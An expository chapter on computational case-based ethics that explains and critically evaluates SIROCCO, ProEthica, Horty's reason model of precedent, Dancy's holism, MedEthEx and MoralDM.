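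citation overlap = (2 × provision overlap + case overlap) / 3

Suppose two opinions cite two provisions each and share one. P and R are both ½, so the provision overlap is ½. The overall figure is about 0.67 if one opinion also cites the other, and about 0.33 if no chain of citations connects them. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement, but they found that 77.2% of direct citations were between opinions that shared at least one provision.

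For each of the 64 cases transcribed by then, they listed up to ten others whose citation overlap with it exceeded a threshold, and measured how many of these were among the ten SIROCCO selected. They repeated the test at thresholds from 0 to 1. SIROCCO did significantly better than random selection at every threshold, and it improved as the threshold rose to about 0.8, when only the most closely related cases remained on the list.

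They also tried matching facts at three higher levels of the hierarchy, so that "employs" could match "hires the services of". This gave no overall improvement, and at the higher thresholds exact matching was slightly better. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller had also been suspicious of abstract matches. But abstract matching did help with some individual cases. For Case 70-4, whose two most important facts appeared in no other case, exact matching found none of the cases on its list, while matching two levels up found all of them. Abstract matching seems to help most when no more specific match is available.

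Later experiments tested McLaren's main hypothesis, that the board's links from principles to facts help to predict what is relevant to a new case. McLaren and Ashley (2000) reported that a program using this information predicted the relevant provisions and cases more accurately than competing methods without it. In a fuller account, McLaren (2003) compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the operationalization information (an ablation experiment) and with a program that searched the full text of the opinions. The complete SIROCCO did better than both.

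The ablation is the more informative of the two comparisons. Both versions of SIROCCO had the same chronologies, so the difference between their results came from the board's links. The text-search program worked from raw prose, while SIROCCO used cases that people had spent many hours transcribing. SIROCCO's advantage over that program could come from the links, the chronologies, or people having read the opinions first.

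### ProEthica: language models as transcribers

McLaren and Ashley admitted that transcribing a case was neither easy nor quick, and the 64 cases in their 1999 test were less than a sixth of the opinions then available. Language models can now do much of this work. Christopher Rauch, a doctoral student at Drexel University, and his adviser Rosina Weber built ProEthica, which uses a language model to turn the engineering board's opinions into structured cases. They present it as a continuation of McLaren's approach.

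Rauch (2025) described an early version in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*. He argued that language models may refer to professional codes but have no procedure that keeps their answers consistent with those codes, and that the models sometimes invent material. He therefore paired the model with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The ontology limits what the model can record about a case and gives the system something to check its output against.

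A year later, Rauch and Weber (2026) demonstrated ProEthica on Case 24-2, an opinion about the use of artificial intelligence in engineering practice. The system divides a case into nine kinds of component.

| Component | Example from Case 24-2 | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Engineer; client | 4 |
| Principles | Hold public safety paramount | 18 |
| Obligations | Verify designs generated by AI | 18 |
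| States | The engineer lacks competence in AI | 16 |
| Resources | A provision of the code | 29 |
| Events | The client requests an AI design | 3 |
| Actions | The engineer uses AI without verification | 7 |
| Capabilities | The engineer can hire specialists | 20 |
| Constraints | The engineer cannot certify work beyond his competence | 18 |

The components depend on one another. A professional role brings principles, which give rise to concrete obligations. States and resources make up the situation in which the obligations apply. Events prompt people to act, and capabilities and constraints determine what they can and may do. Starting from roles fits Ashley and Keefer's observation that their more experienced students tended to begin with the duties of the person's position.

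The language model goes through the opinion three times. It first extracts the roles, states and resources, then the principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and finally the actions and events, with their order and causes. Each pass builds on the results of the previous one, and the model gets the definition of each component from the ontology. If it finds something that matches no existing class, it proposes a new one, and a person decides whether to accept it. For Case 24-2, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain.

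The small number of corrections to the more than 130 extracted items is a poor guide to how accurate the extraction was. A reviewer looking at 74 principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities can easily let a doubtful one through, and will find it even harder to notice a missing one. ProEthica's users approve what the model has written, which is much faster than SIROCCO's transcription but probably less attentive, because SIROCCO's transcribers had to think about every fact as they wrote it.

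Next, the system analyses the case as a whole. In Case 24-2 it identified two tensions between principles, such as efficiency versus competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as prompt delivery versus proper validation. It also listed five actions the engineer could have taken but did not, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Truth-Teller's users had to supply such alternatives themselves. The last phase turns the material into an interactive timeline with decision points, links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

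Some of what the system stores as description is already judgement. One causal chain in Case 24-2 runs from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation. Lack of competence may well cause a bad design, but whether using the design violates an obligation is for an ethics board to decide. Similarly, the analysis assigned the case to a pattern called "AI competence boundary violation". Case 24-2 included the board's discussion and conclusions, so the model could have taken such judgements from the text. A new dilemma has no such text, so the model itself would be making any judgement that an obligation was violated.

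### How well ProEthica finds precedents

To retrieve cases, ProEthica converts each extracted item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Many search systems embed whole passages, but ProEthica embeds the nine kinds of component separately, so users can see which components make cases similar. They can search for cases with the same principles, or for cases with similar roles in which people acted differently.

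*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested this method on 119 of the board's cases. As in the tests of SIROCCO, the retrieved cases were compared with those the board itself had cited. The methods that used the components found the cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than embedding whole sections of the opinions.

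A multiple of chance is hard to interpret without knowing how long the program's list is. If the program returns ten of the other 118 cases, a random list would include any given precedent about 8.5% of the time, so 3 to 8 times that rate would be about 25% to 68%. If it returns only five, the range is about 13% to 34%. With either length, a committee that relied on the list alone would often miss a precedent that the board had cited.

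The result supports Rauch and Weber's claim that dividing a case into ethical components helps, because the comparison with whole sections used the same board's opinions. It would be less encouraging for new dilemmas if the components came partly from the board's discussion of a case, because that discussion tends to use the language of the precedents it cites, while someone with a new dilemma has only the facts.

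The board's citations are also an imperfect standard. McLaren and Ashley noted that citations between cases were fairly sparse in their collection. If the board overlooked a good precedent, or saw no need to cite it, a program gets no credit for finding it. Some of the results counted as failures may therefore be useful, though nobody can tell how many without asking engineers to read the cases.

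For his doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) asked people with engineering training to rate ProEthica's analysis. They judged each of its five views of a case helpful. These ratings are a reason to keep developing the tool, but they are weak evidence that it improves anyone's judgement, because a clear, well-organised display can seem just as helpful when the analysis behind it is wrong. Measuring an improvement would require comparing analyses that people wrote with and without the system.

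| | SIROCCO | ProEthica |
|---|---|---|
| Who structures the case | A person, using a restricted language | A language model, with a person reviewing |
| What a case contains | A chronology of facts, with links to provisions and past cases | Nine kinds of component, with relations of time and cause |
| How it finds similar cases | Counts of shared facts, then a comparison of structure | Similarity of embeddings, component by component |
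| What the retrieval tests measured | Agreement with the board's citations | Agreement with the board's citations |

### From a relevant precedent to a verdict

Neither program's retrieval test measured whether it could judge a case, and a program that finds the right precedents may still be far from the right answer. McLaren and Ashley did not intend SIROCCO to reach conclusions. Rauch and Weber have a more ambitious aim for ProEthica, which is to help ethics committees determine whether a professional acted ethically, though Rauch also describes the system as an assistant to human judgement and not a replacement for it.

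Engineer A's case shows why it may not be. Case 82-2 is highly relevant to that case on the citation measure, so a program that failed to retrieve it would lose marks. But the board cited Case 82-2 to set it aside, and anyone who followed it would have wrongly advised Engineer A to keep quiet.

Changing a single fact shows the same point. Suppose Engineer B had told the client about the technician's suspicion. Fact 12 would then read "informs" instead of "does not inform". SIROCCO's first stage counted both as the same type, so every score would stay the same and the program would pass on the same candidates. The board's complaint against Engineer B would largely disappear, but retrieving the same cases would still be right, because the cases that help to condemn an engineer's silence are also the ones to consult when he has spoken. A good retrieval program should therefore often return the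 same precedents for two situations that deserve opposite verdicts.

Precedents can also conflict. Engineer A's problem resembles both Case 82-2 and Case 90-5. A program should retrieve both, but doing so only reproduces the dilemma. Similarity scores will not resolve it. If Case 82-2 scored 10 and Case 90-5 scored 9, it would not follow that Engineer A should keep quiet, because the extra point might come from a shared detail such as the hiring of an inspector.

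The board's rankings of one provision over another come closer to what is missing, since they record which consideration prevailed. But the board made each ranking for particular facts. In Case 92-6, it ranked safety above the interests of a client who gave the firm other work. That ranking may not extend to a case where the engineer has explicitly promised confidentiality and knows of the danger only at second hand. To get from a retrieved case to a verdict, a program needs an account of when a past decision settles a new case.

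## Precedent as a ranking of reasons

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed an account of when a past decision settles a new case. When a court has reasons on both sides, its decision shows which ones it treated as more important, and later courts must decide consistently with that ranking. Horty calls this the reason model and develops it in a book on the common law (Horty 2025). It grew out of a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, which Horty made precise by describing cases with factors, as CATO did. He thinks people reason the same way at home and in ordinary conversation, so the model may apply to moral decisions too.

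### How a decision ranks reasons

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) restate the model's definitions compactly in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. An invented engineering example illustrates them. It has four factors and is much simpler than the ethics board's real opinions.

| Factor | Favours |
|---|---|
| d1: other people are in danger | Disclosure |
| d2: the client caused the danger | Disclosure |
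| k1: the engineer promised confidentiality | Silence |
| k2: disclosure would gravely harm the client | Silence |

A fact situation is a set of factors. In the situation {d1, k1}, other people are in danger and the engineer has promised confidentiality, but the client did not cause the danger and disclosure would do the client no grave harm. A reason for an outcome is a set of factors that all favour it, so {d1}, {d2} and {d1, d2} are the possible reasons for disclosure. A decided case consists of a fact situation s, an outcome x, and a reason X for x. Every factor in X must be present in s.

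Suppose the board has decided one case. A client caused a danger to other people, and the engineer had promised to keep it confidential. The board held that he should disclose it because other people were in danger:

({d1, d2, k1}, {d1}, disclosure)

This decision creates a priority order among reasons. Let Y be a reason for the outcome that won and Z a reason for the outcome that lost. The decision ranks Y above Z exactly when

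X ⊆ Y and Z ⊆ s

The board's reason prevailed over everything on the other side, so it also outranks any part of it. Any reason that includes the board's reason is at least as strong. Here the board ranked {d1} above {k1}, and therefore also {d1, d2} above {k1}. It did not rank {d2} above {k1}, because it did not rely on the client's fault. It ranked nothing above k2, because k2 was absent.

A case base is inconsistent if two of its decisions rank the same pair of opposing reasons in opposite orders. A decision-maker may add a new decision to a consistent case base only if the case base stays consistent. An outcome is forced when deciding for the opposite outcome would create an inconsistency, whatever reason the decision-maker gave.

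Another engineer now faces {d1, k1}. He has made the same promise about a similar danger, but his client did not cause the danger. The only reason for silence is {k1}, so deciding for silence would rank {k1} above {d1}. The board ranked them the other way, so the precedent requires disclosure.

There is a quick test for whether a precedent forces its outcome in a new situation. The new situation must contain the precedent's whole reason, and every opposing factor in the new situation must also have been present in the precedent. If no precedent passes the test and there is at least one opposing factor, the decision-maker can also choose the opposite outcome, because giving all the opposing factors together as the reason is always consistent with the precedents.

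### Leaving the reason out

The result model uses the same definitions but ignores the reason the court gave. It treats all the winner's factors together as having outweighed all the loser's. HYPO used precedents in much the same way. Horty now prefers the name "a fortiori model", after the inference that a new case at least as strong as a decided one must be decided the same way.

On this reading, the board ranked only {d1, d2} above {k1}. In {d1, k1} the client is not at fault, so the argument for disclosure is weaker than in the precedent. A decision for silence would rank {k1} above {d1}, which does not contradict the board's ranking, so the situation is open.

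Suppose instead that disclosure would also gravely harm the client, which makes the situation {d1, k1, k2}. The board has never weighed such harm, so this situation is open under both models. A strict rule that engineers must disclose whenever other people are in danger would require disclosure here.

| New situation | Strict rule | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d1, d2, k1}, the same as the precedent | Disclosure | Disclosure forced | Disclosure forced |
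| {d1, k1} | Disclosure | Disclosure forced | Open |
| {d1, k1, k2} | Disclosure | Open | Open |

Even in an open situation, the reason model limits which reasons a decision-maker can give. In {d1, k1, k2}, an engineer could justify silence by citing the harm to the client, with or without the promise. He could not cite the promise alone, because the board has already ranked danger above it.

Liu and colleagues also explain the difference between the models by treating a case base as partial information about a classifier, a function that gives each possible fact situation an outcome or marks it as undetermined. Under the result model, the classifier must give each precedent the outcome it had. Under the reason model, it must give that outcome to a version of the precedent that omits any of the winner's factors the court did not rely on. Under the reason model, the board's decision about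 {d1, d2, k1} therefore counts as a decision about {d1, k1}.

Liu and colleagues prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier fits it in this way and satisfies a condition they call two-way monotonicity. Under this condition, if a situation has outcome x, adding factors that favour x or removing factors that oppose x must leave the outcome unchanged. Both models depend on this general form of a fortiori reasoning.

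The reason given for a decision affects how many later cases it settles. If the board had relied on d1 and d2 together, the reason model would have given the same answers as the result model. Suppose the board next decides {d1, k1, k2}. If it chooses silence because of k2, it ranks {k2} above {d1}. It must then choose silence in {d1, k2}, where the engineer has promised nothing, but {d1, d2, k1, k2} is still open because the board has not weighed the client's fault against the client's loss. If it instead chooses disclosure because of d1, it ranks danger above both opposing factors. With only these four factors, it must then choose disclosure whenever other people are in danger.

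### Distinguishing and overruling

Lawyers more often describe precedent as rules that later courts amend than as a ranking of reasons. Horty uses a household example to compare the two descriptions. Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, has done his chores but has finished neither his dinner nor his homework. Jack sends him to bed because his homework is unfinished.

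Max could object that Jo made a rule letting children of nine or over stay up. Jack can reply that the rule now has an exception for unfinished homework. This exception meets both conditions on distinguishing that applied to the trustee's gifts, because it keeps every condition of the earlier ruling and is compatible with the earlier result. Limiting the rule to children who have finished their dinner would also have kept Max from the television, but Jack could not have done this because Emma had not finished hers.

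The reason model gives the same answers without a rule. Jo ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner but not above unfinished homework, so Jack can refuse Max because of his homework but not because of his dinner. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that the two methods are equivalent.

Although the two accounts agree, Horty prefers the one based on reasons, partly because it explains why courts accept those two conditions. If a court may improve a rule, it is not obvious why it may only narrow it. On his account, the conditions allow exactly the decisions that are consistent with the rankings already made. His account also draws a sharp line between distinguishing a precedent and overruling it. An engineer who stays silent in {d1, k1, k2} because of the harm to the client distinguishes the board's precedent, but one who stays silent in {d1, k1} contradicts it, which only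 someone with the authority to overrule the board could do.

The same method applies to open-textured terms. Suppose a court has to decide whether roller skates are vehicles in Hart's park. They have wheels and carry a person, which favours calling them vehicles, but they are also quiet, which counts against it. If the court holds that they are not vehicles because they are quiet, it has ranked quietness above the other two features. Later courts must then also allow in a quiet scooter with no further relevant features. An electric car is quiet too, but it weighs a ton, and the court has not ranked quietness above weight.

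Ranking reasons by precedent can also help decide when a factor applies. Somebody has to judge whether "other people are in danger" in a given case, and a program could store earlier decisions about when the phrase applies. One could read the opinion on Engineer A as ranking a known violation of safety codes above the fact that he was no expert on wiring. A later engineer with second-hand knowledge of a code violation would then have to count the building as dangerous, unless there were another reason not to.

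### What consistency allows

Consistency in Horty's sense is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Suppose a board has made three decisions, each about a conflict between two factors:

- danger to others outranks a promise of confidentiality
- a promise of confidentiality outranks a waste of public money
- a waste of public money outranks embarrassment to the client

Another engineer discovers a danger to others. Reporting it would embarrass his client, and he has made no promises. Under the definitions, the board's three decisions leave this situation open, though most people would think they settle it easily. No decision has weighed danger directly against embarrassment, and the definitions do not allow rankings to be combined to derive new ones. The board could choose silence to spare the client embarrassment, and its case base would still be formally consistent.

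A designer could exclude this decision by requiring that rankings form chains. The board's members would then be committed on many conflicts they had never considered, and a single careless decision could affect a long series of others. Whether that is acceptable depends on how carefully people make the original decisions.

Bench-Capon found that factors lose information about degree, and this matters more when one decision can force another. If a board ranks danger above a promise because a roof is collapsing, the stored ranking also requires disclosure of a loose handrail. Horty extends the reason model to features that vary in degree, but he finds that the ranking of reasons must then be refined too.

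### Acquiring moral knowledge piecemeal

Horty and Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher who has worked with him at Maryland, proposed using the reason model to give computers moral knowledge. Designers of machine ethics systems have often either written general principles into a program or trained it on examples. Written principles fail on exceptions that nobody foresaw, and it is hard to tell what moral information a trained program has learned. Canavotto and Horty want a hybrid in which people supply decisions about particular situations and the program works out what those decisions imply.

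*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the proposal as copying three features of the common law. People build up the body of moral information one decision at a time, so nobody has to rank all the reasons in advance. Different people can make the decisions. They make each one in response to the circumstances of an actual case, without trying to cover every possible case.

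Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, the report of a research seminar, include a summary of a talk by Canavotto about this work, which by then also involved the philosopher Eric Pacuit. She suggested a robot childminder as a possible application. Horty's household shows how such a robot might work. Suppose the factors for letting a child stay up are

- n: the child is nine or over
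- c: the child has done the chores

and the factors against are

- f: the child has not finished dinner
- u: the child has not done the homework

The parents' two decisions are then

- Jo's decision about Emma: ({n, c, f}, {n}, stay up)
- Jack's decision about Max: ({n, c, f, u}, {u}, go to bed)

Max has done his homework but has skipped his chores and not finished his dinner. His situation is {n, f}, so Jo's decision forces the robot to let him stay up, even though he has done less than Emma had. If he had finished his dinner but skipped his homework, his situation would be {n, u}, and Jack's decision would force the robot to send him to bed. A visiting seven-year-old cousin has done her chores but not finished her dinner. Her situation is {c, f}, which neither parent's decision settles. The robot could phone a parent for a decision and a reason, and store both for next time.

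For this to work, Jack and Jo only have to accept each other's decisions, not share a theory of bringing up children. If those decisions conflict, somebody has to resolve the conflict before the program can use these definitions. Whenever the robot applies a precedent, it can tell the children which decision it relied on. Open situations are useful too, because they are the ones where the robot should ask. A program that always picked the most similar past case would give the cousin an answer even if the parents had not settled the matter.

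The robot may need many decisions to learn from. With ten factors on each side, there are 2²⁰ possible fact situations, or about a million. Suppose a decision had three factors on each side and rested on one of the winning three. Under the reason model, it settles every situation that contains that one factor and no opposing factors beyond the original three, which makes 2⁹ × 2³ = 4,096 situations. The result model requires all three winning factors to be present, so it settles only 2⁷ × 2³ = 1,024. Asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts therefore lets each decision in this example settle four times as many situations, though that is still less than half a percent of the possibilities. In practice the same few combinations probably recur, so the robot would need far fewer decisions than these figures suggest.

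People must also give their true reasons. The chores may have influenced a tired parent who says "because you're nine", but the reason model would apply the stated reason to every lazy nine-year-old. A parent who is unsure could cite several factors together, which commits her to less.

Canavotto and Horty's method still depends on people to supply the list of factors and to recognise which ones are present. Suppose Max has done his chores and homework and finished his dinner, but has a fever. A parent would send him to bed without needing a precedent. The robot has no factor for fever, so it finds that he is nine or over and that nothing on its list counts against staying up. It cannot detect that a factor is missing, so it has no basis for asking his parents. They can add the factor afterwards, as courts do when a new kind of dispute arises.

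### When a factor changes sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons. On this view, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it, depending on the other features of the case. If this is right, a factor need not have a fixed polarity, even when no factor is missing from the list.

In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy sees no cause to expect moral reasons to be more rigid than reasons for belief. In his moral example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but perhaps it is no reason at all if I find out that you stole it from a library.

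Suppose that, in the engineering example, the board has decided {d1, k1, k2} for disclosure and recorded d1 as its reason. A new engineer faces the same danger and the same grave harm to a client but has promised nothing, so his situation is {d1, k2}. Both models require disclosure, because his situation differs from the precedent only in lacking k1, which favours silence.

The precedent no longer settles the new engineer's case if one detail is added to it. The client had asked for the promise in order to hide the danger from the people it threatened. The board thought that an engineer who had been drawn into a cover-up had a special duty to undo it, so the promise counted in favour of disclosure. Without that duty, the board would have put the harm to the client first. The new engineer has taken part in no cover-up, so the argument for disclosure is weaker in his case.

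Two-way monotonicity is the step that fails. Removing an opposing factor should leave the outcome unchanged, but only if the factor opposed the outcome in the precedent. Adding a factor can fail for a similar reason. If the client's fault (d2) counts against disclosure in a new situation, adding it weakens the argument for disclosure, even though both models treat the argument as stronger.

Recording the board's reason does not prevent the error. The board's actual reason was the danger together with the promise, but the definitions allow a reason for disclosure to contain only factors that favour disclosure, and the promise, k1, is listed as favouring silence. The person entering the decision therefore has to leave the promise out, and the record wrongly shows the board ranking the danger above the harm to the client.

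Holism allows that some features never change sides. Causing pointless suffering, for example, perhaps always counts against an act. Dancy claims that nothing in the nature of a reason guarantees this, so a designer has to ask about each factor separately. But if every factor might change sides without warning, a past decision would decide a new case only if the two matched in every respect that mattered, including respects nobody had recorded. One side could still cite a precedent, as in HYPO's arguments, and the other could reply that a shared feature counts differently in the new case, but this comparison would raise a question about the new case without settling it.

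### Replies to holism

A designer can try to divide the troublesome factor into finer ones. In the example, k1 splits into "a promise made in the ordinary course of work", which favours silence, and "a promise obtained to hide a danger", which favours disclosure. The board can now give the danger and the promise obtained to hide it together as its reason. The new engineer's situation does not contain that reason, so the precedent correctly leaves the decision open.

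Splitting a factor into finer ones works well when the exceptions are few and known. Otherwise it takes a lot of work, because someone has to reread every earlier case that involved a promise and decide which of the new factors applies. The finer factors can themselves change sides, since an ordinary promise may count for nothing if the client has lied about what it covers. Each split also leaves fewer precedents that match a new situation. If the splitting goes far enough, each case has factors that no other case shares, and the precedents no longer constrain new decisions.

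Another reply is that some reasons cancel others. On this view, the engineer's promise always favours silence unless something cancels it, such as the client's plan to hide the danger. A waiver of confidentiality already worked this way in CATO's factor hierarchy. A program would remove cancelled factors from both the precedent and the new situation, then compare what was left.

A canceller can explain why a reason counts for nothing, as with the stolen book, but it cannot by itself explain why a reason changes sides. To explain that, the client's plan must both cancel the promise as a reason for silence and be a reason for disclosure itself. This seems a natural description of the cover-up, and it suggests that in many apparent changes of side, one reason disappears and another takes its place. However, the reason model's basic definitions do not include cancellers, because every factor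 in them favours one of the outcomes. Cancellers can also be cancelled. If the client later tells the threatened people about the danger and asks the engineer to keep only the business details confidential, the engineer's promise may bind him again. A program would need information about all such connections before it could safely apply a precedent.

Setting a reason aside is different from cancelling it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some reasons are reasons not to act on other reasons, and called them exclusionary. An engineer might work under a code that forbids him to consider a client's financial loss when lives are at stake. The loss is still real, and he may owe the client sympathy or help, but it should play no part in his decision. By contrast, a promise that the client obtained by lying may give no reason to act at all. In a talk summarised in the seminar report,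 Aleks Knoks of the University of Luxembourg objected that Horty's earlier logic of reasons treated excluded reasons as if they had been cancelled, and proposed an alternative that keeps them valid. The distinction matters for a case base because a stored ranking such as "danger outranks loss" would be misleading if the board had never weighed the loss.

A designer can also confine each factor to an issue. One of the seminar's working groups, whose members included Knoks and Pacuit, sketched a model of reasons in which polarity depends on the person and the issue as well as the feature. A polarity function n gives

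n(person, issue, feature) = +, − or 0

where + means that the feature counts for the action, − that it counts against it, and 0 that it is neutral. Engineer A's lack of electrical expertise is an example of a feature that needs this treatment. It counts against accusing his client in public, because he may be wrong about the wiring. It counts in favour of notifying a building inspector, who would know. A single factor called "not an expert", with one polarity for all engineering cases, would get one of these questions wrong.

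Truth-Teller's designers had met the same difficulty with avoiding harm, which gave Victor a reason to speak and Josh a reason not to. Separating issues deals with such examples because the questions are different, but it does not deal with the cover-up, where the person's role and the question are the same in both cases and only the background differs. One could make the issues narrower, until "should this engineer disclose this danger after this kind of promise?" counted as an issue of its own. Precedents about other promises would then no longer apply, which is also the drawback of finer factors. Ciabattoni and colleagues also report two reservations that the group had about its model, that it leaves out considerations that affect other reasons without being reasons themselves and that it covers only choices between two options.

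These replies don't show that polarity is fixed in general, but together they make fixed polarity a reasonable working assumption where a profession or a court has settled which side a consideration favours. The engineers' code settles this for public danger and client confidences, and the ethics board has had decades to find the exceptions. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. He claims that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share what he calls a form of life, and that artificial agents are unlikely to have full moral competence. But he thinks such agents may still be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less.

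Rick's question of whether to tell his mother about his father's affair is much less promising. No board has decided what his father's trust in him counts for, and it could plausibly favour silence in one family and a frank conversation in another. If a program applied a precedent to Rick, it should show him the ranking it relied on and ask him to judge whether each factor counts the same way in his family, since the a fortiori inference assumes that it does.

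## Learning a general principle or keeping the cases

The legal programs kept their cases and compared each new dispute with them. A designer can instead use decided cases once, to find a general principle that agrees with all the verdicts, and then discard the cases. Of two moral programs from the 2000s, MedEthEx, an adviser on medical ethics, extracted a principle, while MoralDM, a model of how people judge dilemmas, kept its cases. MedEthEx grew out of moral philosophy and machine learning, and MoralDM out of the psychology of analogy, so neither design came from legal programs. A more recent group of agents, which learn from a judge's corrections, uses ideas from Horty's work on precedent.

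### MedEthEx: a rule from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had built MedEthEx with a colleague by 2006. They used the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross's theory has no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger when duties conflict. The Andersons wanted a program to learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree.

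They chose a single type of dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept his decision. She has three duties, which are to avoid harming the patient, to promote his welfare, and to respect his autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from +2 (fully satisfies it) to −2 (seriously violates it).

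Suppose a patient irrationally fears an antibiotic and refuses it, though it would very probably cure his dangerous infection. The Andersons count a refusal as fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation and is free of external pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. This refusal is therefore only partly autonomous. The scores below are invented to fit the rule that MedEthEx learned.

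| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Promote welfare | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The learned rule tells the health worker to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously damage the patient's welfare. With scores assigned as in the table, this becomes

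try again if Δautonomy ≥ −2 and (Δharm ≥ 1 or Δwelfare ≥ 3)

where Δ is the difference in the last column. The frightened patient meets the conditions, so the health worker should try again. If he had refused out of a settled religious conviction, accepting would score +2 on autonomy and the difference would be −3. The rule would then tell her to accept, even though he might die. A program that added up the differences would get +5 and press him again, so the rule is not a disguised sum.

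MedEthEx found its rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that cover every positive example and no negative one. It started from the most general hypothesis, that any action is preferable to any other, and narrowed it. In the frightened patient's case, trying again is preferable, which gives a positive example. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, with differences of −4, −4 and +2. The condition Δharm ≥ 1 separates the two examples. But trying again with the religious patient would also satisfy this condition, and in his case it is wrong, so the program has to add Δautonomy ≥ −2. It also needs a separate clause to cover his positive example, in which accepting his refusal is preferable, with a difference of +3 on autonomy. A third patient, whose refusal would deprive him of a great benefit without harming him, could supply the condition on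 welfare.

The Andersons counted 18 possible cases of this dilemma. They gave the program four of them, with the four reversals as negative examples, and the resulting rule was right about the other 14. The test was less demanding than it sounds. The answers counted as right came from a textbook discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree with it. On the scoring used here, the 18 cases combine two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit, and the rule recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of them, so a program that always accepted would have been right more than half the time.

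A person could also have written down all 18 answers, but the learning produced a short principle that people could examine and use elsewhere. The Andersons believed nobody had stated it before. They reused it in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has ignored a reminder. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient would lose, and how many hours each would take. The scores rise over time, and EthEl notifies the doctor when they satisfy the principle.

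The transfer shows how a principle can be applied without details that mattered in the cases behind it. The rule never permits challenging a fully autonomous refusal, but the Andersons' list of what the doctor enters includes nothing about the patient's understanding or state of mind. So EthEl would have to assume that anyone who ignores a reminder is not fully autonomous. That may be true of a forgetful patient but false of one who has decided that the side effects are not worth it.

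The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, describes the general method. Experts first establish cases on which they agree. The designers then work out the ethically relevant features and duties from those cases, derive a principle that balances the duties, and build it into a system. Drawing the duties from cases is a more ambitious aim than taking them from a standard textbook of medical ethics, as MedEthEx did. GenEth (2012–14), a general analyser of ethical dilemmas, extended the approach beyond cases in which a patient refuses treatment.

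### MoralDM: mapping one story onto another

Psychologists have found that people often refuse to trade some things, such as human lives, whatever the benefit. They call these sacred or protected values. In one scenario, a food convoy is heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants chose not to divert the convoy.

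Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues built MoralDM at Northwestern University to reproduce moral judgements, and described it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). A language program translated each story from simplified English into logical statements, with some help from a person. MoralDM then passed the story to two components, one that applied rules and one that looked for analogous stories MoralDM had already solved.

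The analogy component used the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people match relations more than surface features. In one stored story, a road safety programme saved 50 lives a year. Moving its funds to another area would save 200 lives there but lose the 50. MoralDM had decided to leave the funds where they were.

| Stored story | New story |
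|---|---|
| Road safety funds | Food convoy |
| First area, 50 lives | First camp, 100 lives |
| Second area, 200 lives | Second camp, 1,000 lives |
| Moving the funds causes deaths and saves lives | Diverting the convoy causes deaths and saves lives |
| Decision: leave the funds | Inferred decision: leave the convoy |

The story about roads and the one about refugee camps have the same pattern of causes, so the engine could match them despite their different subjects and fill in the missing last line. MoralDM compared a new story with every stored one in this way, kept only the matches above a similarity threshold, and chose the option supported by the largest number of them.

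It also rejected an analogy if the two stories differed in how far apart the outcomes were. This resembles distinguishing in law, although the program checked for only one kind of difference. Two totals A and B counted as close if

|A − B| ≤ k · max(|A|, |B|)

where k, between 0 and 1, rose when a sacred value was involved. If the totals were close, the rule component chose the option that left the sacred value intact. Dehghani and colleagues score diverting the convoy at +900 and doing nothing at −900, set k to 1, and report that the totals are close. Their formula does not give this result, because the totals differ by 1,800 and the limit is 900. Presumably the program calculated something slightly different from what they printed.

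In the researchers' first test, MoralDM matched the participants' choices in all eight scenarios. But the researchers had picked scenarios in which people chose the option with the lower total benefit, so a program that always chose that option would also have matched all eight. The analogy component alone matched five. It failed on the first scenario because it had no stored stories yet, and on two others because no stored story was similar enough.

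In the second test, the analogy component matched people's choices in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the rules matched them in 8. The rules failed, for example, on a question about giving up Israeli settlements, because the program lacked the fact that the land was sacred to Israelis. The analogy component reached the answer using a story about a nature reserve. This is better evidence for keeping cases, since a stored story made up for a gap in the rules. But the researchers had to encode 8 of the 12 scenarios by hand, and people may unconsciously describe a story in whatever way gives the expected answer. Their language program was meant to reduce this risk.

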